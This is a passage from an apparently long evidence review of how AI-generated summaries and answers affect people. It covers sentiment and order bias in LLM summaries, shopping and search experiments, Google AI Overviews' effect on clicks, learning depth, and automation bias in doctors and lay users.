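Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these problems, but none worked for every model and every kind of text. The table shows results from the earlier version of the paper for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews. The last column gives the summary's average similarity to the three parts of the source (higher is better).

| Method | Framing shift | Over-weights the start | Similarity to source |
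|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% | 0.843 |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% | 0.858 |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice | 13.8% | 15.5% | 0.902 |
| Summarise each third separately | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0.910 |
| Tell the model to avoid bias | 15.2% | 22.9% | 0.889 |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% | 0.891 |

The best method for tone reduced framing shifts by only nine reviews in a thousand, which could easily be chance, and it more than doubled the share of summaries that gave too much weight to the start of the source text. It's also an odd choice for a shop, because a model that avoids negative words may match the overall tone of a mostly positive review while leaving out complaints that buyers would want to know about.

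Telling the model to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment did slightly better on interviews, reducing framing shifts from 21.9% to 21.0%. Such general instructions seem to have little effect, and the one in Peters and Chin-Yee's study backfired.

The clearest success was in the news test. The smallest models more often got both a true story and its negated version right when they had to state their confidence with each answer. Phi-3's share of stories with both versions right rose from 8% to 29%, but Llama-3-8B's fell from 21% to 19%.

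### Reversed summaries on Amazon

Amazon shows many shoppers a short AI summary, beginning "Customers say", above the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used four of these summaries to test tone and order separately. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. After each stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, so the researchers could see how far each new source had moved their opinions.

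Every summary had a positive and a negative version. The researchers made one from the other by hand, for example by changing "fast" autofocus to "slow", so both versions covered the same features in the same order. The reviews were real and had ratings of either 4–5 stars or 1–2 stars, but participants saw only the text. Each participant saw all four combinations of positive or negative summaries with positive or negative reviews. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read either the summaries or the reviews first.

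This design avoids the main weakness of the purchase experiment because it compares summaries of similar length and content. On average, a summary shifted people's attitudes by 0.64 points and their purchase intentions by 0.61 points toward its own tone. Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones. The researchers' statistical model implies that a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points if people read it before the reviews, while a positive one raised them by 0.3. If people read the reviews first, the effects were only about 0.6 and 0.2.

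The scale may account for part of this difference. If people already gave a rating of four out of five after reading the seller's description, a positive summary could raise it by only one point, while a negative one could lower it by three. The researchers adjusted for people's previous ratings, but that doesn't remove the upper limit. Earlier research on customer reviews also finds that negative ones have more influence, though, so the difference is probably partly real.

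The effect of order fits what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received. A shopper who first sees a jacket for £300 may think £180 is cheap, though she might have found £180 expensive if she had seen it first. Later information shifts the first impression, but usually not far enough.

In this experiment, anchoring seemed to depend on the source. Summaries had much more influence when they came first. Reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, so they were better than summaries at correcting an earlier impression. When the two sources disagreed, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, compared with 23% after they read the reviews. One participant explained, "I listen to people over AI." The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would side with the AI.

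This analysis compares how much each source moved people right after they read it. It doesn't directly show how much of the summary's influence remained once they had read both. Everyone in the experiment also had to see the reviews, but a shopper on Amazon can stop at the summary and miss the correction the reviews provide.

### Influence that people don't notice

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but according to Wang and colleagues, the summary had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27 to 28% of cases. Participants therefore seem to have underestimated the summary's influence on them.

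People had some awareness of what had influenced them. The sources they ranked as more helpful tended to have had more influence, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2 for both summaries and reviews. Helpfulness also differs from influence, since someone might know that the summary changed her mind and still rank the reviews higher because they gave more detail. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They give almost the same percentage for all cases in which the summary had more influence and for those in which people wrongly credited the reviews. Both can be right only if hardly anyone correctly credited a summary, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

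If the finding holds, warning people not to trust AI may do little good, since these participants already said they preferred human reviews. The researchers suggest showing people afterwards which source had actually influenced them, but the study did not test whether this feedback would help.

The researchers acknowledge that the edited summaries were also more one-sided than Amazon's real ones. An entirely negative summary of a camera's picture, autofocus, reliability and battery is probably rare on a site that makes money by selling cameras. The 1.5-point effect is best read as how much an extreme summary can sway someone who has otherwise seen only the seller's description.

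### One-sided summaries on a search page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 US adults saw an imitation search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

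GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they gave readers no additional facts. For example, one summary on raw milk mentioned digestion, allergies and the immune system but left out every risk described further down the page. Any effect must therefore come from what the summaries selected and emphasized, or from readers seeing the same points twice.

On a six-point scale, a benefit summary raised attitudes by 0.38 points and a harm summary lowered them by 0.40 (*d* of about 0.25 in each case). The average reader of a benefit summary was more favourable than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. This effect is small, but it came from a single look at a page that also contained the opposing arguments.

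Effects on what people said they would do were weaker. Harm summaries reduced intentions to consume the product (*d* = 0.21) and shifted policy views (*d* = 0.23). The corresponding values for benefit summaries were 0.09 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from no effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries influence attitudes, intentions and policy views, but the evidence for the last two comes almost entirely from the harm summaries.

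When the researchers directly compared warnings with praise, the difference in persuasiveness was not statistically significant for any of the three outcomes. The study therefore doesn't show that warnings persuade better than praise, although they did in the Amazon experiment. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

Where a summary appeared mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, with a *d* of 0.17 for harm summaries and a non-significant 0.10 for benefit summaries. The researchers found no effect of placement on intentions or policy support. They attribute the effect on attitudes to anchoring, but a simpler possibility is that more people read the text at the top. The Amazon experiment is better evidence for anchoring because it presented the sources one at a time.

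Benefit summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. The researchers asked about knowledge and trust only after showing the page, so the answers may partly reflect what people had just read.

The artificial setting could have made the summaries more or less persuasive than in a real search. The links had invented addresses and didn't work, so participants couldn't judge a result by its publisher or open it. Someone who recognises a health agency's name among the results might give the summary less weight. But someone who has asked about her own diet may pay much more attention to the answer than someone paid a dollar to look at a page. Participants also answered the researchers' questions immediately, so it's unclear whether their attitudes lasted until the next day.

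### Summaries on a live travel site

All these experiments used summaries that researchers had selected, edited or ordered to be one-sided. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) instead examined the tone of summaries that TripAdvisor publishes. In November 2025, Quan and Shen collected the site's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities, together with 96,630 customer reviews from the previous year. They scored each text's tone with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of emotional words to rate sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

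The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and few reviews, reaching about 0.45 for the weakest. Since nearly every summary scored close to the maximum, good and mediocre hotels looked more alike in the summaries than in the reviews, which makes the summaries less useful to a traveller choosing a hotel.

However, the method probably exaggerates the gap. VADER adds up the scores of the emotional words and compresses the total into a fixed range, so a text with many mildly positive words scores close to 1. Summaries tend to be lists of such words, like "clean", "friendly" and "comfortable". Suppose 85 of a hotel's 100 reviews are enthusiastic and 15 are furious. The average review score will be well below 1, while an accurate summary, such as "most guests loved the hotel but some complained about noise", may score above 0.9.

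Quan and Shen's *d* of 1.30 isn't comparable to the 0.25 in the search experiment, because it divides the average gap by how much the gap varies from hotel to hotel rather than by how much individual people vary. It shows that the gap is consistent across hotels, but doesn't measure how strongly it affects travellers.

The TripAdvisor summaries leaned positive, whereas the Amazon summaries in Alessa and colleagues' study more often toned down praise. But a TripAdvisor summary condenses many reviews, while the models in the other study condensed one at a time. A platform can also instruct its model to be upbeat, and one that earns money from bookings has a reason to. Quan and Shen instead suggest that LLMs learn a positive style in training and fall back on it when they have few reviews to summarize. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

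### From stated intentions to sales

Stated intentions don't reliably show how large an effect on sales will be. In the purchase experiment, more than half of the decisions based on neutral or negative reviews favoured the product. If the question was whether to buy at all, that rate is far higher than any ordinary shop would see, since most visits to a product page end without a purchase. Saying yes in an experiment costs nothing, while a real shopper has a budget, can look at other products and can put off the decision.

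In the search study, the summaries affected attitudes more than intentions, which hints that their influence weakens as a question gets closer to action. In the Amazon experiment, attitudes and purchase intentions shifted almost equally. But participants answered both questions in a row about a product they had no personal stake in, so the second answer may largely have repeated the first. Neither study recorded what participants later bought.

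In a Princeton thesis, *AI Summarization and Customer Decision-Making in E-Commerce* (Zhang, 2026), participants estimated prices and made simulated buying decisions with and without AI summaries of customer reviews. The study did not find the expected increase in purchases, and the summaries had no statistically significant effect on how accurately people estimated prices or how long they took. With a summary, people with a positive view of AI bought significantly less, and people with a negative view took longer.

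These results don't contradict the 31-point gap, because Zhang tested whether review summaries help shoppers in general and did not look for summaries with a reversed tone. Useful summaries may well lower sales of some products by making their faults easier to find. The finding about people who like AI is surprising and concerns only part of the sample, so it needs to be repeated. A non-significant result doesn't prove that summaries have no effect on accuracy or speed.

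For actual sales, the available evidence points upwards. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, followed 3,781 Amazon products from February 2023 to February 2024. Amazon introduced AI summaries in August 2023, but only for some products. The researchers calculated how much sales of those products changed after the launch and subtracted the change for products without summaries:

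effect = (change in sales with a summary) − (change in sales without one)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general rise in online shopping. The estimate was 0.145 on a logarithmic scale, or about 16% more sales. The effect was larger for products that buyers can judge from a description than for those they have to try. It was also larger when customers disagreed in their ratings.

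The 16% estimate depends on some strong assumptions. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so the researchers estimated them from each product's sales rank. When one product climbs in rank, another must fall, so part of the apparent gain may be sales taken from products without summaries. Wang and Wang point out that sellers could not choose whether to have a summary, but Amazon could, and it may have started with products it expected to do well. Sales of products with and without summaries followed similar trends before August, which makes this less worrying. But the months after the launch included Christmas, when sales of popular products could grow faster for other reasons.

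Even if the estimate of a 16% increase is right, it is far smaller than the 60% relative increase in the laboratory purchase experiment. If five in every hundred visitors to a page normally buy the product, a 16% increase adds less than one buyer per hundred visitors, though that is still a great deal of money for a shop the size of Amazon.

Summaries can raise sales by saving shoppers time and answering their questions, or by making a product sound better than its reviews do, so higher sales alone don't show that summaries mislead people. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* separates these explanations with an experiment on an Asian car-sales platform. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 152,634 users to see no summary, a balanced summary or one with only positive points. The summaries were labeled as written by an AI or by a human editor, or had no label.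 The researchers tracked dealer appointments and purchases of cars that cost about $62,000 on average. Comparing the balanced and positive versions isolates the effect of tone on people spending their own money. As the title indicates, the AI label backfired, which may give shops a commercial reason to leave it off.

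## Whether people still read the source

In most of the experiments on tone and placement, the researchers decided what each participant read, but outside the laboratory people choose whether to open the source. The best evidence on how often they open it comes from Google searches.

### Removing the AI Overview

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 1,065 people in the US used a browser extension on their desktop computers for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 used Google as normal. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have adjusted their behaviour to suit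 the researchers.

The extension also recorded which searches would have produced an Overview (about 42% of the total), so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. The table shows clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
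| Clicks per search, Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search that triggered no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The first row shows the 38% drop in clicks mentioned earlier. Overviews also raised the share of searches without a click by 33%, or 18 percentage points. These figures come from the first version of the paper. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), which summarizes the revised version, puts the drop at 39.8% and the rise at 34.5%. The last row is a check on the method. It covers searches where both groups saw ordinary results pages, and the groups clicked about equally often.

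People who saw Overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Over the two weeks, they averaged about 16 clicks from searches that triggered an Overview, compared with about 24 in the group without them.

The entire drop in clicks came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Moving an Overview down might not bring the clicks back, because Google chooses the position and may place Overviews lower for searches in which people want a website rather than an answer.

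According to the trade publication PPC Land, the revised paper found a clear effect in informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample and gained an average of 0.26 clicks each when the extension hid the Overview. The estimates for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or completing a transaction were too noisy to distinguish from zero. The evidence that Overviews reduce clicks is therefore clearest for informational searches, where a wrong answer could also do the most damage.

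People with and without Overviews were about equally likely to leave a page within ten seconds or return to the results, and they stayed for about as long. By these measures, the lost visits were as serious as the remaining ones. Google has described the clicks that remain after an Overview as "higher-quality", but if Overviews mainly removed the least useful clicks, such as a glance at a page to confirm a date, people without Overviews should have made more of these brief visits.

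Overviews displaced about 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable with AI tools, compared with 0.15 among everyone else. They also had a larger effect on people over 37, the median age.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people check an Overview, because people may open a page for another reason, such as booking a table, or may read the short extracts under the links without clicking. The most direct way to check an Overview is to open the pages it cites, but Agarwal and Sen found that links inside Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

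### What unchanged satisfaction shows

After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they could find things, each from 1 to 5. The averages were around 4 and almost identical with and without Overviews. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience.

The ratings measure how searching felt, and the experiment did not test what people had learned or decided. A traveller who reads in an Overview that she doesn't need a visa, when in fact she does, might not discover the error until she gets to the airport. Before then, she would give the search the same rating as a traveller who got a correct answer, so equal satisfaction is compatible with better decisions, worse ones or no change.

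Overviews could also be useful without affecting the ratings. Participants rated two weeks of searching, and more than half of their searches would not have produced an Overview anyway. If an Overview saved 20 seconds on each of 40 searches, the total would be about 13 minutes over the two weeks. Few people would notice that saving or change a five-point rating because of it.

The survey could detect larger differences. People sent to AI Mode gave ratings about one point lower than the control group's, although many others sent there had already dropped out or found a way round the extension. The most dissatisfied had probably left, so the true drop may be larger. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 among people using Google as normal. The dropout makes the AI Mode comparison much less reliable than the one between showing and hiding Overviews.

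### The Pew browsing data

The Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, had found a similar pattern in a more representative sample. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to other results pages.

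These gaps don't show what Overviews caused, because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types "how many grams in an ounce" wants a number, while someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website. The first search is more likely to trigger an Overview, but it would probably produce fewer clicks even without one.

Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each person's habits and for a query's length and grammar, but they state that their data can't support causal claims. In their model, an Overview was associated with 46% lower odds of a click for a simple three-word query. For an eight-word question with a noun and a verb, the odds were about 24% lower, although that estimate is imprecise. The adjustment also can't account for what people wanted. "Paris hotels" and "Paris population" have the same length and grammar, but only the population query has a one-line answer.

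The study also had measurement problems. The researchers downloaded the results pages in April, up to six weeks after people made the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an Overview in between. They recorded at most three cited sources per Overview, so the 1% figure may be slightly low.

According to PPC Land, Google dismissed the Pew findings as based on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Agarwal and Sen's experiment largely answers that objection. It compared similar searches with and without Overviews and found a drop in clicks of about 40%, close to the 47% implied by Pew's figures. The absolute click rates differ much more, partly because Pew counted only the next page a person visited after each view of the results.

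People can click on fewer results per search without reading fewer websites overall. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of people who began using LLMs at different times, and found a lasting increase in the number of different websites they visited. But some people may start using an LLM because a new job or course requires more research, which could itself explain the increase. Visiting more websites also doesn't mean that they are checking the LLM's answers.

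### What readers learn

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, to test whether people learn less from an LLM's answer than from searching the web. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of them. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden, researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the advice.

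Across the experiments, people who used LLM answers spent less time on their research and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. The advice was shorter, less original, and more similar from person to person.

The second experiment tested whether the difference arose only because ChatGPT and Google gave people different information. It gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one ChatGPT-style summary, and let them enter only one query. The summary still led to shallower learning by the researchers' measures, so the difference can't come entirely from the information provided. A third experiment, on healthier living, compared Google's ordinary links with its AI Overview and had similar results. Other participants then rated the advice from this experiment, and Melumad and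 Yun report that recipients were less likely to adopt advice based on LLM summaries.

They also tested a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on any link, and that the links did not make learning any deeper. Melumad (2025) wrote in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people had little motivation to open the sources once they had the summary. One in four is far above Pew's 1%, but it covers a whole paid research task, whereas Pew's figure is for a single visit to a results page.

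Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn by finding sources, comparing them and working out how they fit together, and a summary does that for them. This is plausible, but the experiments measured depth through people's own reports, the wording of their advice and other people's ratings. They didn't test what people knew about gardening. Advice based on nearly identical summaries is bound to be similar, but it may still be correct. If 20 people all say to plant tomatoes after the last frost, the lack of originality does no harm. Participants' pay also didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a real garden to plant might have read more.

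Studies that measured learning more directly have mostly found no clear difference. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to research a familiar debate, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research. The researchers counted the new arguments and graded each person's reasoning from 0 to 4. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, and the chatbot users spent more time on the task.

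With roughly 100 people per group, that study could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.4 or larger. Most adults have also heard the arguments about bottled water or school uniforms before, so neither tool could teach them much that was new.

In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 students use ChatGPT for one topic and Google for another, then write an essay on each. Expert graders found no broad difference in quality. However, a study this small would detect only large effects, and the students could consult their notes while writing, so the essays are weak evidence of what they remembered. Marois et al. (2026) examined memory and found similar performance across tools, although mental workload and search strategies differed. They concluded that how people interact with a tool affects learning more than the tool itself.

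Whether people ask follow-up questions could explain some of the disagreement between studies. People may learn less when they read one answer and stop, but about as much when they keep asking questions, as some of Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users presumably did. This is a guess from comparing different studies, but it fits Melumad and Yun's second experiment, in which nobody could ask a follow-up question.

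### When it makes sense to skip the source

Melumad accepts that an LLM is fine for a quick factual answer. If someone needs only the boiling point of ethanol and the summary gives it correctly, opening a web page just takes up time.

People didn't read every source before AI summaries either. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of searches ended without a click when the AI Overview was hidden, compared with about 72% when it was shown. The Overview therefore stopped people from clicking in only about 18 of every 100 searches that showed one.

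Whether skipping the source costs those 18 searchers anything depends on the time they save, the risk of a mistake and how much they would have learned. Suppose that opening the source takes *t* minutes, the summary is wrong with probability *p*, and the source would reveal the error with probability *q*. Let *L* be the cost of acting on the error and *K* the later value of anything else the reader learns, both measured in minutes. Opening the source is then worthwhile if:

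*p* × *q* × *L* + *K* > *t*

Suppose a claim in an AI summary has a 4% chance of being wrong, close to the share of Overview claims that conflicted with their cited pages in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study. If reading the source takes two minutes and would reveal half of all errors, each check has a 2% chance of catching one. Unless the reader learns something else useful, checking is worth the time only if a mistake would be worse than losing 100 minutes. Getting a film's release date wrong is much less serious than that, but a mistake about a visa could ruin a whole holiday.

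Melumad and Yun's experiments are relevant to *K*, which is close to zero for a fact that someone needs once. *K* may be large for a new landlord reading about tenancy law, because she will face many decisions on the subject. Saving two minutes on each question could leave her worse off even if every summary is correct.

Readers have to estimate the risk from the summary, which doesn't show what it has left out. It's also unclear whether people open more sources when a mistake would have worse consequences, because the informational searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment include both trivial and serious questions.

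## Automation bias: when people accept wrong AI input and when they ignore right input

People who don't open the source have to decide how much to trust the AI's output. In some experiments, people accept wrong answers they could have corrected, and in others they discount predictions that are better than their own. Most of these experiments test recommendations or direct answers rather than summaries.

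### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking an AI's output takes effort and usually finds no errors, so skipping the check may be sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Summaries of long documents are a difficult case because they are hard to verify.

Earlier correct answers also build trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and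 45.5%. Since everyone started with ten correct suggestions, the experiment can't show how much those contributed to the later errors.

Fluent wording may also contribute to automation bias, because an LLM can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Finally, how much people rely on an AI depends on how they rate it against themselves. They will follow it too often if they overrate it, and too rarely if they overrate their own judgement.

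### Trained doctors with partly wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

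Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

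These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those errors did not affect the other three cases, the gap in the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The 14-point gap combines the damage done by wrong recommendations with the lost benefit of the right ones that the other group received, and some physicians who got wrong recommendations might have done no better alone. The trial also had no untrained group. Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped.

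### Asking a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included the comparison that the physician trial lacked. Its three experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

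In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory answered the questions alone, and another 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

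People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from offloading, in which people use a tool but keep thinking for themselves.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer. Its wrong answers were the ones people often reach on their own, so someone who entered "10 cents" after asking it may already have believed that. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions. If the whole drop came from the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points, which means roughly a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would otherwise have been right.

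The data also don't fully support the word "surrender". The researchers could see what people asked and answered, but not whether someone had read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. They therefore couldn't distinguish people who checked badly from people who didn't check at all.

People with the chatbot reported 77.0% confidence on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so the people using it averaged only about 51% accuracy. Their accuracy was about five points higher than that of people without the chatbot, but their confidence was 12 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. Those who said they trusted AI followed its errors more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

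### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per question did not make people rely on the chatbot more. People with the limit consulted it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for people without one, and the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). The time limit lowered accuracy by a similar amount with and without the chatbot. Part of the drop came from unanswered questions, which the researchers counted as wrong.

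The time limit seems to have affected people's ability to correct the chatbot more than their willingness to ask it. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the time limit cut the share of answers they corrected by about 12 points, to 6.2%. It also made people more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answer but give another wrong one.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had become more selective about which answers to accept. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

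The experiment introduced money and feedback together, so its results don't show which one worked. People learned from the feedback that this particular chatbot made mistakes, and someone who had just lost 20 cents by trusting it had good reason to check the next answer. A recruiter or an asylum official rarely gets anything comparable, such as a same-day report of which summaries were misleading.

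### The accuracy at which an AI starts to help

These results make it possible to calculate how accurate an AI has to be before access to it helps. Let *b* be people's accuracy alone, *r* their accuracy when the AI is right and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p*, people with access to it will on average be right with probability

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

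Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *p* gives the break-even accuracy:

*p*\* = (*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

Above *p*\*, access raises average accuracy, and below it, access lowers it. The table applies the formula to Shaw and Nave's results.

| Experiment | Alone (*b*) | AI right (*r*) | AI wrong (*w*) | Break-even (*p*\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
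| Online, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Online, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

In the laboratory, even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average accuracy. A right answer raised accuracy by about 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by only 14, because people who get most of these questions wrong by themselves have less accuracy to lose. With bonuses and feedback, people's unaided accuracy was much higher, so the AI had to be more accurate to improve it. The online figures are rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Their margins of error are nearly 20 points either way, so the gap between 31% and 53% could be due to chance.

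The formula assumes that *r* and *w* stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, but people who know that an AI is reliable will probably follow it more, which raises *r* and lowers *w*. It also assumes that the AI's errors are spread evenly across easy and hard questions, as they were here because the researchers assigned them at random. A real AI's errors would do less damage if they fell mainly on questions that people also get wrong, and more if they fell on questions that people find easy. Finally, the formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in a hospital, missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

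Passing the break-even point is also a low standard, because it only requires people with the AI to do better than people without it. Suppose the laboratory chatbot had been right 90% of the time. With the same *r* and *w*, its users would have got about 67% of the questions right, far more than the 46% they got alone but far less than the chatbot's 90%. Most of that shortfall would have come from not asking the chatbot, so the same people can rely too much on an AI's wrong answers and still make too little use of its right ones.

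### Radiologists who discounted good predictions

Professionals can also under-use AI output that they have already seen. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average.

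In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Alex Moehring said that the experiment involved more than 225 radiologists and that the AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's predictions. Seeing a prediction made them more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient did not have a condition, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

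The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. One is AI neglect, which means giving the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy deserves. The other is treating the prediction as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist were looking at the same image. Someone combining the two correctly would calculate

final odds = starting odds × evidence from own reading × *new* evidence from the AI

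Suppose the starting odds of pneumonia are even. The radiologist's reading of the image puts them at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and the AI's estimate is also 3 to 1. If the two estimates come from separate evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both come from the same shadow on the lung, the AI's estimate adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 75%.

This may explain why uncertain predictions did harm. An uncertain prediction adds little to what the radiologist has already seen, so a radiologist who adjusts to it is mostly counting the same evidence twice. Moving even part of the way towards a confident prediction helps, because it is usually based on strong evidence.

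Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using AI. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society.

### What might separate the two patterns

Expertise might explain the difference. Radiologists have years of practice at reading X-rays, whereas few people have practised trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced readers did best when the suggestion was wrong, but even they read fewer than half of those mammograms correctly, so expertise doesn't reliably turn over-reliance into under-reliance.

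How much people gain from AI may depend as much on how well they know their own accuracy as on the accuracy itself. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined data on 227 radiologists. Those who were less accurate without AI gained more from it, as did those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy. These are correlations, and some of the radiologists with low unaided scores may just have had a bad run and would have improved even without AI.

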